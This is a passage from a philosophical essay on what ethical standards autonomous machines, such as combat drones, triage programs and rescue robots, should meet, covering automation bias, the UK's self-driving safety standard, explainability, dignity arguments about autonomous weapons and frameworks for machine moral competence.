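These examples suggest that the first premise is false if "ethical standard" includes conduct standards. Someone who thinks only people can be bound by norms might answer that a norm about a machine's conduct is really a norm about people. On this view, "the drone must not attack hospitals" is short for "nobody may send a drone that attacks hospitals". This is largely a dispute about words, but it matters in practice. Suppose a contract requires a search robot to detect people in smoke in 95% of trials, and the robot passes. In a real fire, it misses a child, who dies. The robot met its specification, because the contract allowed for some misses. To judge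 whether 95% was good enough, the fire service needs a standard outside the contract, and the obvious one is the standard it would apply to a human searcher.

### The practical case against "ethical" AI

Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible (use of) AI*, object to calling a machine "ethical" because of how the label affects people. They fear that it encourages a false expectation that an AI system will always behave well. It may also lead people to think that the burden of behaving ethically lies with the system, when it should lie with the people who build and use it. For the same reasons, they prefer "responsible use of AI" to "responsible AI". All four researchers worked at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Joseph Lyons also led the 2021 work that set out requirements for treating a machine as a teammate, so someone can accept the word "teammate" and still object to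 calling a machine "ethical".

Lyons and colleagues limit their argument mainly to military systems that have no social awareness and inherit their makers' values. Such systems are bad at understanding context, and ethical judgement often depends on who is involved, what the local norms are and how those norms change with the situation. They therefore want to assess the person and the machine together, with people deciding questions of value. They don't oppose research on machine ethics.

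One of their examples is a rescue robot that finds a victim, announces that it would like to help, and then drives past because it is following a fixed route. If a human rescuer did this, the victim would think the rescuer was a liar or a coward, but the robot just has no authority to leave its route. Describing the robot with words like "benevolent" is misleading because we expect people who offer help to be able to stop and give it.

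Erskine describes how people might come to shed their responsibility. The Super aEgis II, a robotic gun turret developed in South Korea, can find, track and shoot targets by itself, but an operator currently has to enter a password to unlock it and then give the command to fire. An operator who routinely accepts the turret's choices may start to feel that he is following its instructions, even though the decision is still his. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Erskine adds that people often feel less responsible when they think they share the responsibility. If the other party is a machine that cannot bear any responsibility, the person is still fully responsible.

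Lyons and colleagues do not report an experiment testing whether the word "ethical" has the effect they fear. Automation bias also affects people who use machines that nobody calls ethical, so changing the word may achieve little by itself. Their warning is plausible, but most of its practical value is in their five proposals for responsible use.

They first propose that developers, military leaders and users all learn some ethics and enough about AI to know its limits. They also propose better documentation. A "model card" is a short document that describes what a trained model is for, how well it performs and when it fails. A "datasheet" describes the data used to train it. A commander who read that a target-recognition program had been trained only on desert landscapes would hesitate to use it in a city. Lyons and colleagues suggest testing people's understanding by asking them to interpret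 a model card.

Their third proposal is human-centred design, in which designers study what people value in a particular task and build controls that let those people understand and direct the machine. The fourth is run time assurance, a separate program that monitors a complex system as it runs and changes its inputs or outputs when necessary. Finally, they propose that people and machines train together in increasingly difficult scenarios, including morally contentious ones, until the people can predict what the machine will do.

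The F-16 fighter has a form of run time assurance that prevents the pilot from flying into the ground. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up sharply, and compares this with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts that the time to recover is about to run out, it takes control and performs the manoeuvre. Lyons and colleagues credited it in 2023 with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. It works because "do not hit the ground" is easy to express in numbers. Ethical rules are harder to express this way, such as a rule on whether a similar program in a car should be allowed to cut off another driver to avoid hitting the car in front.

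These proposals also need standards for the machine's conduct. An engineer who writes a program to stop a drone from firing at hospitals has to decide which of the drone's actions are unacceptable. Officers who put the drone through a morally contentious exercise have to decide what a good response would be. People choose the standards and answer for the results, but they apply the standards to what the drone does. Lyons and colleagues have a good case against making the machine answerable and against exaggerating its competence, but not against judging its conduct, because their own methods depend on doing so.

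They are also right to look at the person and the machine together. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* notes that each party can act correctly while the combination goes wrong, especially if neither monitors the other properly. For example, a drone might correctly report that a lorry is carrying weapons, and a pilot might correctly apply the rules for armed vehicles, but neither might notice that the lorry has since parked beside a school. An inquiry that examined only the pilot would miss the drone's part in the error.

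### The word "teammate"

Some critics object to calling a machine a teammate at all. In *Human Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) dismisses pictures of a human shaking a robot's hand as a misguided cliché and rejects the idea that autonomous machines can replace human responsibility. In a chapter published online as *Hitting the Books*, he argues that computers are very different from human teammates and are not responsible participants. He prefers to call them "tele-bots", to suggest devices under human control. According to HFES's *Book Review*, this is one of four such choices of metaphor in his book, along with "supertools" over "intelligent agents".

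The philosophers Katie Evans and Scott Robbins and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson similarly object to the word "collaboration". As CASSIS's *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023) explains, they think it implies two parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentions or moral responsibility. A machine may have considerable freedom in how it pursues a goal, but the goal is always chosen by at least one person, whose interests may differ from those of the people working with the machine. In most workplaces, for example, the employer will own the AI "co-worker".

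Suppose a hospital sets up a triage program to keep beds free, while the nurses who use it want to treat the sickest patients first. A nurse who thinks of the program as a colleague may assume it also puts the sickest patients first. A new human colleague might also have instructions from management to save beds, but could tell the nurse about them or ignore them when a patient was in danger.

Another objection comes from research on human teams. Good teammates have a shared understanding of the task and of one another, which lets each anticipate what the others will do. A robot without a humanlike understanding of the situation, or any sense of itself, might not do this reliably, and its human teammates might reject it. The robot also doesn't share their risks. If a mission goes wrong, a human wingman may die, whereas losing a drone mainly costs money.

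Nevertheless, in *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) found in an experiment with 56 participants that people who were told they depended on a computer came to see themselves as its teammates. Greenberg and Marble describe a later study by Walliser and colleagues in which participants sent as many messages about the task to an autonomous agent as to a human partner, but sent acknowledgements and comments on performance only to humans.

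These findings describe people's attitudes and cannot show that a computer shares anyone's goals. They may strengthen the critics' case, because people who form such bonds easily can form them with the wrong things. Erskine recounts the test of a mine-clearing robot shaped like a stick insect, which lost a leg each time it blew up a mine and crawled on with the rest. The colonel in charge stopped the test because he thought it inhumane, although the robot could not suffer and was doing the job it was built to do.

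The critics are right about motives and risks, which is another reason not to hold the machine answerable. But a pilot whose drone is supposed to cover him depends on it whether or not it is loyal. A loyal human wingman will often do the right thing in situations his orders don't mention, but a drone has no loyalty, so its designers have to be more explicit about how it must behave. An air force could follow Shneiderman's advice, call the drone a tele-bot, and still judge its conduct by the rules for a human wingman.

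### Language-model agents

Bellaby and Erskine mostly have weapons with narrow tasks in mind. Language-model agents, programs that use models trained on vast amounts of text to carry out tasks, are harder to fit into their accounts. Developers don't write most of these agents' behaviour as explicit rules, and the agents can discuss the law of war, criticise an instruction and refuse to follow it. Greenberg and Marble thought in 2023 that large language models were approaching, and might already have reached, the point where nobody could fully predict the limits of their actions.

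This weakens Bellaby's contrast between machines and soldiers, since some machines can now refuse orders. He could reply that the model's refusals, like its obedience, are its developers' doing because they trained it. But armies also train soldiers to refuse unlawful orders, and we still regard the refusal as the soldier's own. Erskine offers a better test, which is whether the agent can assess its guiding principles and change them for reasons of its own. An agent can write a thoughtful criticism of its instructions, but the criticism may not describe the process that determines its behaviour, and writing it does not ordinarily change the underlying model. Fluent criticism is therefore not enough to establish reflexive autonomy, though such autonomy is harder to rule out here than in the Phalanx.

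O'Keefe and colleagues' 2025 proposal for law-following AI would give agents legal duties without first settling whether they have minds. If this approach is right, a machine can have a duty without being a moral agent, which is a further reason to reject the first premise of the people-only argument. Language-model agents weaken the argument about competence most, because they can at least state and apply norms in situations that nobody listed in advance, but they affect the argument about answerability much less.

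Recent psychological work mostly studies how people see these systems. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* links people's willingness to attribute moral qualities to an AI system with how much they think it has intentions and makes independent decisions. Emotional expressions, personal opinions and displays of confidence can encourage this impression. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* counts the role people give a system among the cues that encourage them to see it as human, so calling it a "teammate" may have this effect. These findings are not evidence that the systems are moral agents.

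*The Embodied Hijack* makes the practical worry of Lyons and colleagues more serious. According to the paper, people who know that language models have no minds still treat them as intentional agents, overestimate their reliability, and become less guarded when a system seems to act like an agent. The paper proposes that human minds developed in a world where signs of agency came from living bodies, so better information alone will not remove the reaction. If so, education may be the weakest of the five proposals, and designers should pay more attention to the cues that make a system seem like an agent. An officer might have little trouble overruling a turret that only displays a target and a password prompt, but find it much harder to overrule an agent that calmly explains, in good English, why the strike is proportionate.

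## The case for a stricter or different standard for machines

One reason to demand more of an autonomous teammate than of the person whose job it does is that an officer may find it hard to overrule a persuasive machine, so someone needs to make sure it is right before it enters service. Armies and hospitals wrote their standards for people, who make mistakes separately and at human speed, often under pressures that we accept as excuses. Supporters of a stricter standard think that machines differ from people in these respects and that the differences matter.

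### Copies, speed and missing excuses

If a drone's software is bad at telling airliners from bombers, every drone that runs it has the same weakness, and an enemy who discovers it can exploit it against all of them. When a human pilot has this weakness, his air force has one dangerous pilot. People share flaws too, since a badly written manual misleads everyone who trains with it, but they don't all react the same way, and one of them may notice and object.

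A thousand pilots and a thousand drones with the same error rate will make about the same number of mistakes in the long run, but the drones' mistakes are more likely to come all at once because the drones are copies with the same flaws. Engineers who correct a flaw can also correct it in the whole fleet. The argument from scale therefore supports strict checks before a machine enters service and a power to ground every copy after one bad failure, but it doesn't show that each drone needs a lower average error rate than a pilot.

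A second concern is that many machines act too quickly for a person to intervene, whereas a sergeant can shout at a soldier who is about to shoot at the wrong car. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, discuss a US system that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells with a radar-controlled Gatling gun. The gun can destroy targets without supervision, but military doctrine requires a person to authorise it to fire so that it doesn't hit friendly forces. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that this person is unlikely to contradict the machine. If they are right, the gun's makers have to build in the restraint that the supervisor was supposed to provide. The argument depends on the task, however, since an operator has plenty of time to stop a search robot that crawls through rubble.

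Machines also lack some human excuses. A soldier who shoots at a car speeding towards his checkpoint may honestly fear a bomb, and a court may excuse him if the driver turns out to be a father rushing to hospital. Arkin argues that a robot guard could hold its fire because it need not protect itself. But if soldiers were standing behind the robot, it would be defending them, and defending others can justify force just as self-defence can.

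Lawyers distinguish a justification, which makes an act permissible, from an excuse, which leaves the act wrong but reduces the blame. Self-defence is usually a justification, so a machine that cannot claim self-defence is permitted to do less than a soldier. Panic and exhaustion are at best excuses. An exhausted soldier who shoots a civilian still acts wrongly, so a machine that never tires is under the same rule but cannot be excused on grounds of exhaustion.

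Finally, engineers can test a program in thousands of simulated emergencies, change it and test it again, which no army can do with a recruit. The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes us more responsible for what algorithms decide than for what other people decide. The argument from control is probably the best of the four, because it also applies to slow machines and to machines with no copies. It supports asking for whatever improvement is feasible at a reasonable cost, which may be much less than perfection.

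### The careful and competent driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to draw up principles for assessing whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. This section of the Act had not come into force by August 2026.

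The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), which sets out draft principles published in June, holds self-driving vehicles to the standard of careful and competent drivers. It describes this standard as higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier proposed two alternatives, that the vehicles be as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through his own fault, or that they only be safer than the average driver. Everyone they consulted agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer.

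The Department rejected a standard higher than "careful and competent" because nobody had defined one, it would go beyond the international rules under discussion, and it would delay vehicles that could prevent deaths. The Department cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, as evidence that such vehicles can be safer than the average driver. The research reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. Waymo was studying its own cars on American roads, and the Department cautions that other operators may do worse.

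The draft also has no numerical target, because too few self-driving vehicles operate in Britain to produce statistically significant results. Instead, it lists ten principles about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and operating only within the vehicle's design limits. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* supports both choices on behalf of the technology industry, but asks for more guidance on applying the principles. The standard is still untried. Parliament has yet to approve the final version, and according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), fully autonomous vehicles are not yet available on British roads, and the robotaxis that began carrying passengers in London in September 2026 have a licensed safety driver.

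Britain holds self-driving vehicles to the same standard as human drivers, who commit an offence if they fall below the level of a careful and competent driver. But the vehicles' makers have to provide much more evidence beforehand than a learner does in a driving test. Two of the requirements also have no human counterpart. The vehicles should not cause a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, such as cyclists. They must also improve road safety overall, whereas a teenager can get a licence even if teenage drivers make the roads more dangerous.

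A hospital could apply most of this by comparing a triage program with a careful, well-rested clinician, checking that no group of patients does worse, and restricting the program to the kinds of cases its makers designed it for. The draft also says that any human driving data used for comparison should come from similar places and circumstances. By the same reasoning, a program's record in a quiet city hospital would be weak evidence of how it would perform in a field hospital under fire.

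The standard would be harder to apply in combat. A car that kills someone has almost always failed, but a combat drone may kill someone while doing exactly what it should. The military also has no equivalent of 56.7 million miles of ordinary driving, and an enemy will try to make the drone fail.

The draft also doesn't cover the moment when a vehicle hands control back to a person, which the Department leaves to other regulations. That gap is a problem for human-autonomy teams, because the person and the machine may pass work back and forth all day, and many mistakes will happen as they do so. A careful driver also has fewer duties to the other people on the road than a wingman has to his leader. The driver must avoid hitting them but doesn't have to make sure they arrive safely.

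### What a stricter threshold costs

The Department's point about delay also applies to medicine. In a hypothetical hospital that triages 100 patients a day, or 36,500 a year, clinicians give the wrong priority to 10% of patients, and a new triage system does so to 8%. A regulator insists on 5%, which the developers need two years to reach.

During those two years, the clinicians make 7,300 errors. The system would have made 5,840, so the stricter threshold results in 1,460 extra errors. The improved system then makes 1,825 errors a year, whereas the original would have made 2,920. This reduction of 1,095 errors a year offsets the extra errors about 16 months after the improved system comes into use.

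In general, suppose people err at rate *h*, the available system at rate *m* and the required system at rate *s*. After a delay of *T* years, the required system takes a further *T* × (*h* − *m*) / (*m* − *s*) years to prevent as many errors as the delay added. That period is short when the available system is barely better than people and the required system is much better. But the formula applies only if the developers would not have improved the system without the threshold. If they would have reached 5 errors in 100 within the same two years while hospitals used the earlier version, the threshold adds 1,460 errors and prevents none.

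Now suppose that all the system's errors fall on one tenth of the patients, perhaps because a sensor misreads the blood oxygen of people with dark skin. Of every 100 patients, 10 belong to this group, and the system gives 8 of them the wrong priority. Their risk of an error rises from 10% with clinicians to 80% with the system, while everyone else's falls from 10% to zero. The system still makes fewer errors overall, 8 per 100 patients instead of 10, but the hospital shouldn't use it for everyone.

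A threshold of 5 in 100 would not solve this if the remaining errors fell on the same 10 patients, since half of them would still get the wrong priority. The hospital would do better to use the system for the other 90 and have clinicians assess these 10. That would produce one error in 100 with no delay. But this is possible only if someone has checked the errors group by group and staff can tell which patients the system is likely to misjudge.

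Errors can also cluster on particular days. Suppose the system is perfect on 92 days out of 100 but, after faulty updates, assigns the wrong priority to all 100 patients on each of the other 8. Suppose also that staff can spot and correct up to ten wrong priorities a day before anyone comes to harm. If clinicians make ten errors every day, the staff correct them all. On each of the system's bad days, the staff miss 90 errors, which makes 720 in 100 days. Reducing the bad days from 8 to 5 would still leave 450. An alarm that stopped the system early on a bad day would prevent far more harm than that reduction.

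The numbers are extreme, but they show that a stricter limit on the average error rate is often the wrong remedy. A regulator worried about flaws copied across many machines should ask how errors cluster, whom they harm, and how quickly someone can switch the system off.

### Explaining decisions

Such errors are easier to find and correct if people understand how the system reaches its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that demands for transparency often hold machines to a standard that people could not meet. A bank clerk can give a reason for refusing a loan, but he may have refused it because the applicant was unshaven, without realizing it. People often invent their reasons afterwards, and nobody expects them to show how their brains produced the decision.

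Zerilli and colleagues think an algorithm should give the kind of explanation a person gives. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals. For example, one might say that a program ranked a patient first because it "believed" she was bleeding internally. They fear that stricter demands will keep better systems out of use. A House of Lords committee, for instance, wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems in areas such as medicine, even if those systems were somewhat less accurate.

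Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that explaining a machine's behavior by its beliefs and decisions is sometimes not enough. In 2018 Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor gave its stability software the wrong angle for the aircraft. One could say that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down, but to fix the problem an engineer needs to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. We seldom understand the brain well enough to explain a human mistake this way, but we often can with software, and Günther and Kasirzadeh think we should when the effort and expense are reasonable.

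Their other argument concerns systems that have no humanlike explanation. An image-recognition program may rely on a mathematical combination of pixels that matches nothing a person would call a belief. Other software can produce a simplified explanation of the program's decisions, but people may be unable to check whether that explanation is faithful. In such cases, they argue, people have to rely on an account of the program's design.

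In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that machines may be as transparent as people but thinks their opacity is more dangerous. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments, so we roughly know which mistakes to expect from people, even though we can't see how they make them. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. Hill says that if a new kind of human were equally varied and unpredictable, we shouldn't entrust our decisions to them either. The higher standard for machines would then follow from a rule that also applies to humans.

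Hill's argument doesn't depend on his examples of AI destroying humanity, which many readers will find far-fetched. A triage program might learn to give low priority to anyone whose scan came from a portable machine, something no clinician would think of doing. His argument is weaker for a program that stays the same for years while a hospital records its mistakes. He also finds it reassuring that people's hidden processes are alike, whereas in the argument from copies, likeness is a danger. Both can be right, because a shared flaw is much less dangerous once people know about it and can plan for it.

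In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct, and that this serves the aims of transparency better than transparency itself. Such an explanation suits a nurse, who has seconds to decide whether to trust a ranking and can check a claim about a patient's blood pressure but not a diagram of a neural network. It is less useful to an investigator after a death, because the decision may have been wrong and she needs to know what went wrong in the design. So it seems reasonable to require the machine to give its teammates the sort of reasons a colleague would give, and its makers to give investigators much more. The British driving principles don't cover explainability, because the Department thinks other rules should.

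### Acts that no machine should perform

Some people want to bar machines from certain acts, however well the machines perform them. In November 2026 a UN conference on conventional weapons gave government experts two years to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate. It wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans.

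Concerns about testing and speed could justify banning unpredictable autonomous weapons, but banning all those that target humans requires a further argument, because some might be predictable and accurate. The usual argument appeals to human dignity. Immanuel Kant held that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means, which requires us to recognise them as beings with free will. A machine cannot recognise anyone in this way. So, on this view, a machine that decides to kill a soldier wrongs him, even if the laws of war would have allowed another soldier to shoot him.

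The obvious objection to this argument is that a cruise missile doesn't respect anyone either, and a terrified soldier who fires through a door isn't thinking about the worth of the person behind it. Defenders of the argument can answer that someone at least chose the missile's target, whereas nobody considered whether the machine's victim should die. But an artillery crew may shell a wood without knowing who is in it, and an officer who sends an autonomous weapon into a trench for ten minutes has decided about as much as that crew has. The defenders' answer is stronger when the weapon spends a week searching a city for people who match a description.

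If machines really killed half as many villagers as human soldiers did, a villager would have good reason to prefer the machines. Someone who thinks that dignity must always come first would have to accept the uncomfortable conclusion that she should face twice the risk of being killed so that, if she is killed, a person does it.

The dignity argument also does not fit neatly with a ban only on targeting humans directly. Sparrow and Henschke suggest that in some areas every enemy submarine may be a legitimate target, and that existing AI can tell submarines from civilian objects. A weapon that attacks a submarine targets an object, but it also kills the crew. If a machine's decision to kill violates dignity, it is hard to see why the crew's dignity matters less than a foot soldier's.

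The dignity argument is most persuasive as a reason to require a person to make a real decision about each attack that will kill people. Under that requirement, a drone wingman would have fewer permissions than a human one, however accurate it was, though the argument gives no reason to stop it from shooting down a missile. The same reasoning might also rule out letting a triage program decide, without a clinician, that a patient is beyond help.

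### Machines in command

If a machine should not decide that an enemy will die, perhaps it should not send its own side's soldiers to their deaths either. Discussions of military teams usually assume that people will be in charge of the machines. The defence analyst Paul Scharre calls these teams "centaurs", after the mythical creature with a human head and torso and a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke expect many teams to be "minotaurs" instead, with machines directing people, because they think AI is already better at choosing targets and setting priorities than robots are at crossing mud, loading guns or clearing buildings.

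Sparrow and Henschke find minotaurs in civilian life too. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms direct workers to the items they must collect. Infantry could come under similar direction. The US Army has been developing a headset that shows soldiers tactical information, and has sought AI to detect targets and help plan missions. Officially the AI would only advise. But a soldier who ignored advice from a system with better information might put his comrades at risk, so they think the advice would gradually come to function as orders.

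They concede there are strong moral reasons for this. A machine that tracks everyone's position could prevent friendly fire, and faster decisions could save soldiers' lives. But they offer only arguments and examples, not a trial of such a unit.

One of Sparrow and Henschke's objections to putting machines in command of soldiers is the Kantian one, that a machine would use soldiers as mere means. Another comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if they live under someone's arbitrary power. A machine's power may always be arbitrary, because a machine cannot take part in giving and discussing reasons. But Sparrow and Henschke admit that human commanders also use soldiers for larger purposes, and sometimes cannot justify an order in terms of the soldiers' own interests. They still have a sense that putting machines in command would imply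 that machines matter more than people.

A machine that gives orders should be compared to a human commander rather than a peer. A wingman owes his leader warnings and cover, while a commander must also give only lawful orders, avoid wasting soldiers' lives, and prevent or punish their crimes. Someone who thinks a machine should meet the standard of the role it fills must therefore ask more of a machine that commands than of one that serves as a wingman. A human officer would have to take over the duties a commanding machine could not perform, such as holding disciplinary hearings.

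Human subordinates must also be able to refuse unlawful orders, but a soldier may not recognise an unlawful order when it appears as a red outline around a figure in his headset. A machine that directs soldiers should therefore show them the grounds for classifying a target as lawful, in a form they can check in the time they have, and should let them decline without penalty. Some lorry drivers already work under systems that assign their routes, monitor their driving and may penalise them automatically. If a hospital made nurses justify every departure from a triage program's ranking, the program would in practice be their supervisor, even if the hospital called it a teammate.

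## What ethical competence would require of a machine

The people who buy a machine have to decide how much ethical competence it needs, whether it takes orders from nurses or in effect gives them. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) distinguishes three levels, which she takes from an earlier scheme. Tools such as search engines have operational morality. They have no autonomy or social awareness, and their only values are those their engineers built in. Assistants have functional morality. They act independently and follow hard-wired rules to respond to ethically relevant features of their surroundings. Full artificial moral agents can reflect on their own behaviour, argue about it and adjust it to their partners and the situation. Dignum thinks a machine needs this level to work as a partner.

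In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now, the philosopher James Moor advises engineers to aim for explicit ethical agents rather than full ethical agents. Explicit agents can process ethical information and reach reasonable decisions when principles conflict. Full agents, such as normal adults, also have free will. Moor argues that explicit agents would be sophisticated enough to be useful, whereas full ethical robots might never exist. He calls machines with precautions built into their design implicit ethical agents. *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (2025) gives the example of a cash machine that won't pay out more than the customer has in the account.

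Even explicit ethical reasoning may be more than some teammates need. In Dignum's levels, autonomy and moral sophistication increase together, but a drone wingman could have wide discretion over how it flies and still follow hard-wired rules about when it may fire. Over open sea, where situations vary little, those rules might be enough. A slow, unarmed search robot may need more than fixed rules, because it will often meet situations its designers did not foresee.

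### A casualty nobody reported

Suppose an earthquake has brought down part of a block of flats. On the third floor, a rescue crew is treating a woman whose legs are pinned under a concrete beam. The crew needs to give her fluids before lifting the beam, because freeing crushed limbs too soon can stop the heart. The commander loads a robot with the fluids and two tourniquets and sends it up the stairs. On the second landing, it passes a man lying behind a fallen door and bleeding heavily from the thigh. Nobody has reported him. The robot has a camera, a microphone, a loudspeaker, an arm that can tighten a tourniquet, and a radio that works only in parts of the building.

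Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, divide moral competence into five elements: a moral vocabulary, a system of norms, moral judgement, moral decision and action, and moral communication. The list is meant to describe what ordinary people expect of one another, not to define "true" moral competence. They also distinguish moral competence from moral agency and think a machine could have some of the elements without the others. The robot on the stairs needs at least a little of all five elements.

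Without a moral vocabulary, a robot has only the categories of its navigation software, and it treats an injured man as an obstacle to steer around. It needs the concept of a casualty, and it has to distinguish casualties the commander knows about from those he doesn't. It must also connect the word "casualty" with a groan, a pool of blood or a warm shape behind a door. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, regards recognising a morally charged situation as a machine's first problem. The robot's sensors will sometimes confuse a person with a rolled-up carpet beside a hot pipe. Checking a carpet wastes a few seconds, but a person the robot ignores may die, so it should treat a doubtful shape as a casualty until it has looked more closely.

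Several norms then apply. The robot should deliver what the crew depends on, should not abandon a person it has found, should not add to the danger, and should get the man's consent to treatment if he is able to give it. The first two conflict because helping him takes time and supplies. The duty to report him conflicts with none of them if the robot can send a message as it drives. Malle and Scheutz point out that people's norms depend on context and form flexible hierarchies, in which concrete rules serve broader principles and values. A rule against touching strangers makes sense in a hotel corridor but should give way here.

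Moral judgement is about what somebody has done. The robot has found a man on a landing that chalk marks show another crew had already searched. The crew may have been careless, or the man may have crawled there later. According to Malle and Scheutz, people who blame someone consider whether he caused the harm, whether he meant to, and what he could have done differently. In their example, about three quarters of people judge that a woman who left a shop with a T-shirt she hadn't paid for did so intentionally, but learning that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room suggests that she didn't. The robot needs to report that a landing marked as searched had a casualty on it, because the commander may be relying on the same crew's other marks, but it doesn't need to decide whether the crew was to blame.

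Malle and Scheutz look for signs of reasoned choice in moral decision and action. The machine should represent its goals and options, look for missing information, weigh values and probabilities, and settle on a plan it can still revise. They don't think it needs empathy if it can take account of people's pain in some other way. That seems right, but a human rescuer who has to leave a bleeding man will worry about him and go back to check, and designers would have to program a robot to go back.

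Designers and commanders should settle in advance which choices the robot may make alone. It could reasonably stop to look, speak to the man, send his position and leave a light beside him, because these steps take only seconds. It could also apply one of the tourniquets if the commander had approved it beforehand, the man agreed or was unconscious, and the delay stayed under two minutes. But a person should decide whether to give him the woman's fluids, whether to cancel the delivery, and whether he is beyond help. The commander knows things the robot doesn't, such as how long the woman can wait and whether another crew is nearby.

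This arrangement fails if the robot cannot reach the commander by radio. In an interview with Brown University (2014), Malle asks what a medical robot should do if a cancer patient begs for more morphine and it cannot reach the supervising doctor. Scheutz describes a similar case in which the robot knows that the drug would be harmless. He suggests that a human carer would decide based on how severe the pain was, how much empathy she felt, and whether she could justify breaking the rule afterwards. Making a robot wait for permission does not avoid the decision, because the patient suffers while it waits. The commander should also tell the rescue robot what to do if nobody answers. For example, it could apply the tourniquet, continue with the delivery, and report the man as soon as the radio works.

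The crew will want to know why the fluids arrived late, and answering them requires moral communication. Malle and Scheutz think a machine should give reasons to justify breaking a norm intentionally, and explain the cause if it broke one by accident. The robot delayed intentionally, so it should report that the man was bleeding heavily, that nobody answered its calls, and that the tourniquet took ninety seconds. If it also knocked rubble onto his hand, it should explain that a step gave way and that a slower approach would have prevented the accident. The distinction matters because if the robot logs a deliberate delay as a fault, its owners may send it for repair when they should be reconsidering its instructions.

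### Checking each action against rules

Arkin's ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. It converts sensor data into statements such as "the target is near a hospital" and checks them against prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war and the rules for the mission. It lets a weapon fire only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. It then searches for a combination of weapon and release point that limits civilian harm to what the target's importance is supposed to justify.

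In one simulation, an armed drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because it classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another, the drone found a convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. These simulations show that the logic works when the inputs are correct. But Arkin's team used hypothetical figures for each weapon's damage and assumed that the drone could identify its targets accurately, which is much of the difficulty in a real war.

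Arkin told Robohub that his team had also developed a version of the governor for health care. A rescue robot with the original design would leave the man on the stairs behind if its planning software proposed driving on to the crew. The governor would approve this action because it breaks no prohibition and fulfills the obligation to make the delivery. The governor evaluates only the actions that other software proposes, and nothing has proposed stopping. Designers could add an obligation to stop for unreported casualties, but the governor would still approve driving on because it requires only one obligation to be met, and the delivery meets that condition.

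The governor was built for weapons, which can usually avoid doing wrong by not firing, but a rescuer can do wrong by doing nothing. Scheutz considers whether designers could handle this by adding inaction to the robot's list of forbidden actions whenever it would be wrong, and having the robot choose the best permitted action. But in some situations every option, including inaction, would be forbidden. If the robot then fell back on its ordinary measure of benefits and drawbacks, it might call for help for a badly wounded person instead of carrying him to hospital, because carrying him would use too much energy.

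Legal rules are also only a minimum. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose rating a weapon's legal compliance and separately noting whether it can do more than the law requires. For example, a soldier under fire from a child may legally shoot back, but may also look for a way to avoid doing so. A governor that checks only whether the shot is legal would not search for an alternative.

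### Scoring agent, deed and consequence

A machine could also score its options and choose the best. *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* proposes doing this with the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, a theory of how people make moral judgements. According to the theory, they consider the character of the person who acted (*A*), what he did (*D*) and what happened as a result (*C*). The machine rates each option from 1 to 5 on all three, and people decide how much weight (*w*) each rating gets:

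Moral value = (*w*₁ × *A*) + (*w*₂ × *D*) + (*w*₃ × *C*)

Suppose the rescue robot weights agent, deed and consequence at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Stopping to treat the man might rate 4 for agent, 3 for deed (because it delays an ordered delivery) and 4 for consequence, a total of 3.7. Reporting him and driving on might rate 3, 4 and 3, a total of 3.3, so the robot stops. But if the delay would probably kill the woman upstairs, the consequence rating for stopping might fall to 2, lowering the total to 2.9, and the robot should drive on. The choice depends on how long the woman can wait, information the robot has only if the crew has provided it.

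Adding up ratings also lets a good result compensate for a serious wrong, as the paper's own example shows. A robot in a collapsed building can free a conscious man only by amputating his leg. In one version it amputates without his consent, and in another it asks him first. The deed gets 4 out of 5 in both versions, while the agent gets 4 for not asking and 5 for asking. Most people would think that amputating a conscious man's leg without asking deserves more than a one-point penalty. Designers could prevent such trade-offs by having the machine rule out certain acts before it scores the rest.

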